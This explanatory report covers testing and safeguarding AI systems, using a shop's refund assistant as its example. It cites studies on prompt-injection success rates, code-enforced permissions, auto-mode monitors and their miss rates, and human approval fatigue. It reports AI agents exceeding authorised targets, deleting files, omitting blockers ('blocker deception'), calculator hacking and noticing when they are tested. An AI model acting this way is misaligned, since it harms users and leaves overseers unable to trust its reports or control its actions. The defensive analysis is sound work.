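Simulation can only find failures that occur in the sampled conversations. OpenAI does not expect its version to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Testers need deliberate attacks and hard cases to find failures that rare, so OpenAI continues to use both.

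Tools create a different problem. If the unreleased model could really delete files or send messages during the test, it could cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent. If it has no tools, the simulation is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues addressed this by having another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tried it on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees and gave the imitator four aids:

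- the original conversation, including any tool failures
- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- examples of earlier tool responses
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not change anything

A separate model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. This test doesn't show that the simulation produces the right failure rates. The researchers also compared simulated and real use of GPT-5.4 and found similar misbehaviour rates. That is better evidence, but the comparison covered only OpenAI's own staff.

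OpenAI has continued to use the method. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company cautions in the same document that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### What a small team can copy

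#### Replay the product's own conversations

Once its assistant has been live for a month, the shop can test a new model or new instructions by replaying a few thousand past conversations. The team should choose them at random, because a sample of complaints would be another set of hard cases. It also has to remove personal details and check that the shop's privacy terms allow this use.

The replay needs a simulated refund function that returns realistic answers without moving money. It should copy the live system's flaws. For example, if its order record updated instantly, rather than overnight as the live one does, the replay would never reveal the double refund that the STPA analysis found.

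The team should also replay the same conversations with the old version. If the old version fails at a different rate in the replay than it did in real use, the replay is unrealistic. OpenAI now forecasts changes by comparing one simulation with another, so that faults in the set-up affect both.

A small sample can reveal only fairly common failures. At GPT-5.4's real rate, the team would expect to see calculator hacking about once in 3,000 replies. Comparing versions takes even more data. Kaur calculates that a team would need about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

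#### Release to a few customers first

In a limited release, the team gives the product to a small share of customers and expands it if the results are good. If the shop started with 200 of its 20,000 daily conversations, a failure rate of 1% would cause two failures a day instead of 200. Staff could check all 200 conversations each day. After 15 days without a failure, they would have checked 3,000 conversations, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.1%.

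These conversations are better evidence than 3,000 invented ones because real customers started them. The shop should still choose the customers at random, because volunteers may be more patient or better with technology. Timing matters too, since a release in a quiet week in February will not represent the returns after Christmas.

Staff must also check what happened to the money, since a polite conversation can still end in a wrong refund. The release conditions should state which result would stop the expansion. OpenAI similarly restricted internal use of GPT-6 Astra before giving it to more staff as a coding agent. It also monitored every task in which the model used tools, with alerts to people who could stop the work.

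#### Measure the same things after launch

Before launch, the team should write down the failure rates it expects and how it will count failures. For example, it might predict wrong answers about deadlines in 0.5% of conversations and wrong refunds in fewer than 0.1%. After launch, it draws a random sample of conversations, applies the same definitions and marking instructions, and compares the results with the forecast. A large error in the forecast would show that the tests were unrealistic, even if the product was safer than expected.

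Changes to the testing method can make a forecast hard to check. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its simulation so much since making them. A team that improves its marking instructions should keep the old ones and apply both versions to the same sample until it has checked the outstanding forecast.

The team should also expect misbehaviour rates to vary under the same model. Williams and colleagues found that these rates often varied more while one model was in use than they changed between that model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from updates to the model's instructions, and some from changes in what people asked. If wrong refunds double in the week of a kettle recall, the shop should not blame a new model until it has compared the old and new models' results on the same kinds of question.

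IMDA recommends retesting after each significant change. It also recommends routine reviews, which need only a smaller selection of the original tests. Complaints may reveal subjects that the tests never covered, and the team should add tests for them.

### Products with no users yet

A new product has no conversations to replay, so its team has to borrow or invent them. Williams and colleagues tested borrowed conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

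Old public conversations are therefore of some use for a general chatbot, but they would be less useful to the shop because few people in WildChat were trying to return a purchase. The shop's own emails, phone transcripts and returns forms are a closer match, although people may write differently to a chatbot. The team can sample these records at random, turn each into an opening message and count failures by type of request.

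A company without such records can ask future users to try the product or have a language model play the customers. IMDA suggests both, as well as generating more test questions from a small set of real ones. Simulated customers are cheap and can produce thousands of conversations, but the product's failure rate in those conversations may not match its rate with real customers. The team chooses the simulated customers' personalities and problems, so it is likely to leave out any it hasn't thought of.

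Borrowed conversations can't show how people will behave once the product exists. Members of the bargain hunters' forum will only look for a phrase that triggers refunds once there is an assistant to try it on. A new product should therefore start with a smaller release than an update to an established one. The shop could have staff approve every refund until it has enough real conversations to calculate a rate.

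## Experiments on safeguards added by the application team

Staff approval of refunds is one of several safeguards the shop could add around its model. Some safeguards make a failure rarer, while others limit the damage it does. If a filter stops nine out of ten wrong refunds, the tenth could still be for any amount. A cap on each refund doesn't change the number of mistakes, but it keeps each one to an amount the shop can afford.

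| Safeguard | Example at the shop | Failures it addresses | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | "Never promise a refund outside the policy" | Broken business rules, excessive agreement | Rarer |
| Retrieved documents | The assistant answers from the current returns policy | Fabrication, outdated answers | Rarer |
| Input and output filters | Software screens pasted text and outgoing replies | Prompt injection, leaks, unauthorised promises | Rarer |
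| Permissions in code | The refund function pays only the original card | Agents exceeding their authority, prompt injection | Rarer, with less damage from what remains |
| Spending limits in code | Refunds stop at a daily total | Runaway or repeated actions | Less damage |
| Human approval | Staff confirm refunds above $200 | Cases that need judgement | Rarer |
| Undo | Staff can cancel a refund before the money leaves | Mistakes that someone notices soon enough | Less damage |

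### Instructions to the model

Instructions are the cheapest safeguard because a team only has to write them, but nothing outside the model enforces them.

Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested the effect of telling a model its token budget. A small, freely available model tried to repair 136 faulty programs, four times each. With no budget, it used an average of 10,088 tokens per run. When the instructions stated a budget of 1,532 tokens but nothing enforced it, the average was still 9,281. The share of successful repairs also changed little, from 73.5% to 76.5%.

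The experiment also tested an unrelated sentence of similar length to the instruction, a control that would improve most tests of instructions. When code enforced the budget without telling the model, the model succeeded in 53.5% of runs. Adding a sentence about the budget raised the success rate to 57.9%, but adding the unrelated sentence instead raised it to 60.7%. A team that compares a new instruction only with no instruction could therefore credit the wording with an effect that any extra sentence might have had.

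Instructions about manner are especially unreliable. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined whether a conversational agent in a randomised trial followed its instructions. The agent was told not to be overly agreeable, but it validated users in 51.7% of its turns. It followed only the rules that were easy to check, such as a two-sentence limit on replies, which averaged 2.3 sentences. An earlier version with a milder warning had validated users in 84% of turns, so firmer wording may have helped, although the two versions also had different users.

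Where a rule appears also affects whether a model follows it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gives agents tasks that they can fully complete only by breaking a rule. gpt-oss-120b broke the rule 64.9% of the time when it was in a document and 12.9% when the user stated it. A team should therefore put its most important rules in the request rather than in a handbook that the model has to consult.

Precise limits can work well under favourable conditions. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), no agent proposed a forbidden command after the researchers added a written statement of what each task allowed. But the researchers had derived these statements from the correct answers, so the statements had no gaps. The experiment also included no attacks on the agents.

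The effect of wording depends on the model. *ScopeBench* (2026) found no significant difference between a casual message and a formal document that set the same limits. But in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), compliance by Grok and DeepSeek models collapsed when a rule was worded more softly than a direct command, while three other models were unaffected. Claimed authorisation from a manager sharply reduced compliance across the models. A customer can easily tell a shop's AI assistant that a manager has approved her refund, and the assistant has no way to verify the claim.

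An instruction can also be lost during a long session. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those 56, software had removed the instruction while condensing the session to save space, so even a perfectly obedient model would have missed it.

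### Answers tied to retrieved documents

Retrieval lets the model copy the returns deadline from the current policy instead of guessing it. Retrieval can still fail because of the search and reading errors that component tests are meant to detect. Natanzi and Tang warn that someone may also have planted false statements or instructions in the document store. They recommend accepting only approved sources, labelling where each passage came from and checking that it is still current.

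Their survey gives no error rates with and without retrieval. Another company's figures would be only a rough guide, because the benefit depends on the documents and on what customers ask. The shop can run its own test by asking the assistant the same 200 questions about returns with no documents, then with the current policy, then with last year's policy. The difference in error rate between the first two runs measures the benefit of retrieval. The third run measures how often the assistant repeats an error from an outdated page. The shop should also count how often the assistant declines a question that the policy answers, because these refusals are the drawback of the safeguard.

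### Input and output filters

A filter checks text before it reaches the model, or checks a reply or action before it takes effect. The simplest filters look for forbidden words or commands, so rephrasing can defeat them. In 52 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a filter judged a command by its text rather than its effect. For example, blocking the usual command for deleting a file does not stop a program from deleting the file another way.

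A second model can judge the action instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has such a filter called auto mode, and OpenAI's Codex has one called Auto-review. In a comparison reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the filter | With the filter |
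|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

The filter appears to have stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. So few attacks succeeded against the unprotected Claude models that the test could not measure how much protection auto mode added. The published results do not include how many legitimate tasks the filters disrupted.

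Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives separate figures for false alarms. Auto mode allows actions on a safe list and checks the rest in two stages. The first is a quick check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the filter checks that action again with more careful reasoning.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
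|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Because there were only 52 real cases, the full filter's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter correctly classified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had consented to. For example, a developer who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed changes may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

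These filters judge a coding agent's actions. A filter that looks for unauthorised promises in the shop's replies could have very different error rates.

#### Why most alarms can be false

Anthropic accepted more missed harmful cases to get fewer false alarms. This can be sensible because harmful cases are usually rare, so even a filter that classifies most conversations correctly can be wrong about most of the ones it flags.

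Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the shop's conversations is harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On a day with 20,000 conversations:

- 20 conversations are harmful, and the filter flags 18 of them.
- 19,980 are harmless, and the filter flags about 200 of them.
- Only 18 of the 218 alarms are correct, or about 8%.

At two minutes per alarm, staff would need more than seven hours a day to check them all and would find a real problem about every 24 minutes. If the filter blocked conversations automatically, it would turn away 200 innocent customers a day.

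With the error rates of Anthropic's quick check, only about 1% of the alarms would be correct. Using both stages would raise this to about 17%, but the filter would miss about two more harmful conversations a day.

#### Why a second filter may add little

Two filters protect much better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each misses 10% of harmful messages. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past both is

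10% × 10% = 1%

But if the second filter misses 60% of what the first one missed, the share is

10% × 60% = 6%

Two filters can each miss 10% of harmful messages and miss many of the same ones. Out of 1,000 harmful messages, the second filter could miss 60 of the 100 that got past the first and 40 of the 900 that the first caught. Testing each filter separately would not reveal this overlap, so the team has to run both on the same messages and count those that neither stops.

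Two filters are more likely to make errors on the same cases if they use the same model or see the same misleading text. Anthropic removes one source of shared error by hiding the agent's explanations from auto mode's filter, so a plausible but mistaken argument for deleting something cannot influence both the agent and the filter.

### Permissions enforced in code

A tool will often carry out any correctly formatted command, even one that company policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that the customer may then hear that all went well even though the booking is wrong. Code can prevent this by checking each command against the rules and the current records before running it.

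Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested such checks on a public set of simulated customer service tasks. Three models each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times, both with and without the code. The models received the written policy in both conditions, so the code was the only difference. When the code blocked a command, it returned an explanation so that the model could try a permitted route.

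| Tasks and model | Success without code checks | Success with code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Airline, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Airline, average | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail, average | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The checks added little time. The average airline task took 70.7 seconds with them and 67.1 without, and retail tasks took almost the same time either way. The checks raised success because a forbidden cancellation counted as a failed task, and blocking it gave the model another chance.

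Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often agents broke the rules. They used the same airline and retail domains with a smaller model, gemma-4-26B, and counted only commands that changed something, such as a booking. On airline tasks, 66.3% of these commands broke a rule without code checks and 2.6% with them. On retail tasks, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. In most violations, the agent acted without the customer's confirmation. If one "yes" from the customer can cover several changes, the airline rate without checks drops to 36.8%, but the improvement is still large.

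The checks cut the number of changes the airline agent made from 353 to 116. Its task completion rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, while the retail agent's fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, but both differences could be due to chance.

Code enforces a rule strictly even when the rule is wrong. Yu and colleagues used a model to turn the written policies into rules. One draft rule required customers to prove their identity before any action, including the lookups that established their identity, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft airline rules for similar faults. The final rules still refused some cabin upgrades that the policy allowed, and they left two retail clauses uncovered, which accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations.

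#### The cost of blocking prompt injection

Palumbo and colleagues also compared defences against prompt injection. They tested GPT-4o, an older model, on 97 ordinary tasks and in 949 runs that included an attack, and repeated the whole set five times.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 79.0% |
| Repeat the user's request after each batch of tool results | 14.1% | 83.7% |
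| Allow only the tools that the request seems to need | 4.2% | 72.4% |
| Check in code where each action's details came from | 1.7% | 57.3% |
| Code checks and the repeated request together | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Repeating the request was the only defence that did not reduce the number of tasks the agent completed, but it stopped fewer than half of the attacks. Code checks stopped nearly all of them, but also prevented the agent from finishing more than a quarter of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise do. In a separate test with GPT-4.1-mini, an instruction not to leak secret files failed in all five trials. Code rules prevented every leak, and the model still completed the legitimate task, although five trials are very few.

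An example from Yu and colleagues shows why the agent completed fewer tasks. A user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. A sensible rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. The account number appears only in the bill, so the code refuses the payment, as it would refuse one to a thief's account. In one group of tasks, the rules reduced the share that the agent completed by 76 percentage points.

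The shop's rule that refunds go only to the original card should block few legitimate refunds, because the order record already shows which card was used. The rule would not stop the assistant from telling a customer that they will get a refund, so the shop still needs to check the assistant's replies.

### Spending limits enforced in code

A spending limit stops an agent after it has used a set amount of money or computation. When Nabi and colleagues enforced their 1,532-token budget, average use fell from 10,088 to 630 tokens per run. The success rate fell from 73.5% to 53.5% because the limit stopped 253 of the 544 runs, some of which would otherwise have succeeded.

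A looser limit might have kept much of the saving with fewer failed repairs. Without the budget, 136 runs reached a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and those runs probably account for most of the tokens used. A team should therefore check how many tokens its successful tasks normally use before it chooses a limit.

An application's code has to check the budget before each call to the model. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed reports of agents that overspent, some by repeating a failed step. In one of Khan's tests, all 30 runs with this check stayed within budget, and all 30 runs without it went over.

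Several agents that share a budget can overspend it if each reads the same remaining balance before any of them has recorded its purchase. Khan reproduced this fault in 30 out of 30 runs. Versions that properly controlled access to the balance never overspent. However, those using a simple estimate set aside four to six times the actual cost of a call, and a more exact estimate added about one to two seconds to each call.

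The shop's daily refund cap could fail in the same way, because the assistant and the phone staff both draw on it. The payment software should reserve each refund's amount before starting the payment.

### Human approval

People can make judgements that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a loyal customer deserves an exception. Human approval fails as a safeguard when people approve requests without reviewing them.

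For the August 2026 announcement of auto mode, Anthropic ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with a coding agent and received its usual permission requests. Partway through, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, so 86.4% of the dangerous commands would have run despite the approval step.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, a decline known as approval fatigue. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. Anthropic's figures for the overlap between people's decisions and auto mode's are enough to complete the table.

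| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' errors were correlated with the filter's. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They refused only six, so adding them behind the filter would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110.

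Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default. The testers also were not risking their own data, and engineers responsible for a live database may be more careful than they were. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. The figure is weak evidence on its own, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only 1 in 1,000 were dangerous.

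Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. Careful code review does not replace close review of actions, because a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code.

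Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The survey doesn't show why the groups differed, but a team can't count on its staff to check refunds more carefully just because they have read about PocketOS.

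People can also miss faults in work they have looked at. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed faults that caused visible failures, but often missed hidden defects while feeling highly confident.

Approval requests often give people little help in deciding. Zhong and colleagues recorded commands of up to 330 characters for simple file tasks, and even a short command may not show which files it will change. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests, especially under time pressure. That study suggests telling people, before they approve an action, whether they can reverse it.

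The shop's staff should see the customer's order, the amount, any earlier refund and the reason for the new request. They should also see few enough requests to read each one properly. The shop can check this by occasionally inserting a fake refund request that staff should refuse, with the payment disabled.

### Undoing an action

An undo function can make a loss temporary instead of lasting, though it doesn't make failures rarer. Zhong and colleagues tested such a function with YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files have changed and lets it return to an earlier version.

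The researchers gave Claude Code 11 routine jobs, such as formatting code, in which the command for the job also deleted or overwrote files without warning. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in one job by asking the user first. With YoloFS, the original files survived in all 11. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight jobs. In the other three, it accepted the changes, but the user could still reject them.

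On 112 ordinary file tasks, the success rate was 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the user had to step in 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, and most file operations were about as fast as before. The researchers designed the 11 harmful jobs themselves and kept each project to at most 41 lines of code, so the damage was probably easier to spot than it would be in a real product. The outcome of the three jobs that the agent got wrong also depended on the user, who might be as tired as Anthropic's testers.

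A mistake is harder to undo once other work builds on it. In *EvoUndo* (2026), saved copies allowed recovery in all 300 tasks when later changes affected different data, but in only 159 of 300 when they affected the same data. If the shop restored yesterday's order records to remove a wrong refund, it could also erase today's orders.

Some effects occur outside the system. Of the reports with a known outcome that Zhong and colleagues examined, 40% involved damage that was at least partly permanent. For example, an owner can replace a leaked password but cannot undo the leak. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 included a way to reverse an agent's mistakes. Even fewer included a way to reverse outside effects such as payments.

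*Can You Undo It?* (2026) does not consider an undo command enough reason to let an agent act alone. The team also needs a copy of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a tested procedure and a way to protect later work.

A refund no longer meets these conditions once the money reaches a thief's account. The shop can make refunds reversible by holding each payment for an hour, much as Railway now delays deletions. Honest customers would wait an hour longer for their money, and someone would have to check the refunds within that hour.

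## Whether application safeguards stay necessary as providers improve

An online shop that caps its refunds, delays each payment and filters its assistant's replies will sooner or later ask how long it has to keep doing so. Models have improved quickly, and a safeguard that takes a developer a month to build may be obsolete soon after it works. The argument for leaving the problem to providers has four premises:

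1. Each generation of models fails less than the one before.
2. Most failures of applications are failures of the model.
3. The failure rate that remains will be tolerable.
4. Extra safeguards cost money, slow the product down and refuse legitimate requests.

The conclusion depends on all of the first three premises. For example, if half of the shop's wrong refunds come from an out-of-date order record, a better model will not prevent those errors. The fourth premise is a reason to remove a safeguard promptly once it is unnecessary.

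### Do newer models fail less?

Some recent improvements are very large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, reports a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without the live service's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

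A model that failed 48% of the time would have about a one in 700 chance of passing even ten trials in a row, so the change is very unlikely to be luck. PocketOS lost its database to this same failure, which makes it good evidence for the first premise.

OpenAI also reported less fabrication, but it revised its figures on the day of release. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that GPT-6 Astra's rate changed from 4.2% to 2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate. The original figures imply that Astra's rate was about two-thirds lower than Sol's, and the revised figures imply that it was about four-fifths lower. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers tests by two independent firms, also reports a significant reduction in fabrication, although the testers found no major advance overall.

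#### Guessing on hard questions

One of those firms, Artificial Analysis, puts factual questions about subjects such as law, health and business to models from many providers. A model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the right answer, not how often it is wrong overall.

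Google's rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The Decoder later reported rates of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so these rates are not comparable with later ones.

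The rate rose from one version to the next in both pairs with published figures. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an increase from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It also reports 50% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model with a higher rate is not necessarily worse, because stronger models also know more answers. For four models in the table, the published scores are enough to calculate the results across all the questions.

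| Model | Guesses when it lacks the right answer | Correct answers, of all questions | Wrong answers, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | About 65% | About 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | About 57% | 79% | 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 is more likely than Claude Opus 5.5 to guess when it lacks the answer, but it gives fewer wrong answers overall because it lacks the answer less often. Gemini 4 Carbon gives ten more correct answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Argon, and about two and a half more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about four times the benefit of a right one, which is probably true for a quiz app but not for a pharmacy.

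A model can also get a low guessing rate by declining to answer almost every question. On an older version of the test, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. The rate also depends on the effort setting, which controls how much computation a model spends on an answer. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed 4% of the time at medium effort and 11% at high effort. The application team chooses this setting, so it can more than double the guessing rate without changing the model.

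The questions test what a model remembers, whereas the shop's assistant is given the text of the returns policy. For the shop, the rate matters most when the document search finds nothing useful and the assistant must either guess or pass the customer to staff.

#### A new weakness in a better model

In November 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI calls this "blocker deception" in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

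Artificial Analysis found a related problem in a separate test of questions about code. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

In the shop's case, the refund function could time out and the assistant could leave that out, telling the customer that her money is on its way. OpenAI fixed the problem in Codex as an application team would, by writing instructions for its own product. A shop that builds on the same model through OpenAI's developer interface should not assume that those instructions are included.

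Real use has produced reversals too. For example, the rate of "calculator hacking" in ChatGPT roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Supporters of the first premise can reply that providers repair such regressions and that the long-run trend matters more than one release. They are probably right about the trend for many failures, but a team launches with a specific version and needs to know whether that version is better at the shop's tasks. An average over several years doesn't show that.

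The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raises a more basic objection in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He argues that steady scores on alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the challenge grows with each model and the tests become more misleading. OpenAI did find that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, so a good score is weaker evidence of alignment than the same score from an older model.

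#### Prompt injection

Published comparisons of prompt injection provide more evidence about differences between providers than about progress over time. Without filters, Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded about 200 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against the Claude models, which had an average attack success rate of 0.09%. Changing provider could therefore help the shop more than waiting for its current provider's next release.

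Even 0.09% leaves a persistent attacker with good odds. If every attempt had an independent chance of 0.09%, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeded would be

1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 59%

A provider can make repeated attacks harder by blocking the accounts that make them. But an attacker who hides an instruction in a public web page doesn't need an account, and each agent that reads the page gives the attacker another attempt.

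Models can also become less resistant to attack. OpenAI noticed that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules, and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz notes that this only partly restored the lost resistance. Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, but the case shows that a newer model may not keep every defence of the old one.

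### What a provider can fix and what it cannot know

The available counts do not support the second premise, that most application failures come from the model. For example, Jiao and colleagues classified only about 15% of the reported incidents involving children mainly as failures of model behaviour. They attribute such failures to developers, while failures of the setting and its rules depend on the product and the institution that uses it.

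A defender of the premise could object that these counts depend on which cause the researchers choose to record. For example, a more careful model would not have used the stray token at PocketOS, and in that sense almost any destructive act by an agent is a model failure.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context, asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user before a consequential decision. An agent that asked before every irreversible step would prevent many accidents without any work by the application team.

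However, asking helps only if the person who answers knows the facts and has the authority to decide. Three facts about ordinary products show where these conditions are not met.

A provider can't train its model on a refund rule that a shop makes later, such as letting owners of a recalled kettle get a refund without a receipt. A better model will follow the rule more reliably once the shop supplies it, but the shop still has to write the rule down, keep it current and end it when the recall is over.

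An assistant can't verify a user's authority just by asking. A customer who claims that a manager approved her $900 refund will say yes if asked whether that is true. The shop can verify the claim by checking who has logged in and whether a manager's approval is on record. The model needs access to that record, and the refund function should check it too, because a customer can't persuade the function to skip the check.

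An agent can often infer which database is live from a name such as "production", and a cautious model may look for further evidence. But names can be wrong. A database called "test" may have been serving customers since a hurried launch two years ago, and the developer the agent asks may not know. The hosting company's permissions can protect the data even when both the agent and the developer are mistaken.

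Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A provider sells the same model to the developers of both and does not decide which of them connects it to a database.

Some weaknesses come from the application team's own choices. If a developer puts a password in the instructions to the model, a user may be able to extract it. Natanzi and Tang advise treating those instructions as text that users can recover. The provider can train the model to be less likely to reveal the password, but only the team can remove it from the instructions.

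#### Dividing the work

Natanzi and Tang list defences for eight stages of a system's life. Five of these stages show how the work is divided if whoever controls a stage has to protect it.

| Stage | Examples of defences | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|
| Later training | Auditing training data, testing for lost safety behaviour | Provider |
| Retrieval and memory | Approved sources, checks for outdated pages, separate memory for each user | Application team |
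| Prompting and answering | Giving some instructions priority over others, tuning refusals | Mainly the provider |
| Tools and agents | Narrow permissions, human approval, logs of each transaction | Application team |
| Running the service | Monitoring, access control, updates | Each party for its own systems |

The provider can see the same attack against thousands of products and train the model to resist it, while the shop might see that attack once. The provider can also reduce sycophancy or guessing for everybody, and more reliably than a single team's instructions can. A small team would waste effort building its own general jailbreak detector.

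Providers still leave many safeguards to their customers. For example, Anthropic recommends that customers screen answers for unauthorised commitments and have people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

#### Does protection in the provider's app reach other products?

Application teams usually access a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The provider's own app may include safeguards that the API lacks. An employee who tries a question in the provider's app could therefore see a safer answer than customers will get from the company's own application.

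A dispute before the November 2026 US elections concerned this gap. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

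Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. If Anthropic is right, a company that builds a voting assistant on Claude has to replace the missing safeguards itself. The company still has to supply correct dates and addresses if the nonprofit is right, because the web interface's safeguards then made little difference to these answers. Either way, it would be a mistake to test only the web interface before launching a product that uses the developer interface.

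### Is a lower failure rate low enough?

Customers experience failures in numbers, not in percentages. Suppose the shop's first assistant handles 1,000 conversations a day and gets 1% of them wrong, which is ten failures a day. A new model lowers the rate to 0.1%. The shop is pleased, offers the assistant to all its customers and now has 20,000 conversations a day:

| | Conversations a day | Failure rate | Failures a day |
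|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| New model | 20,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

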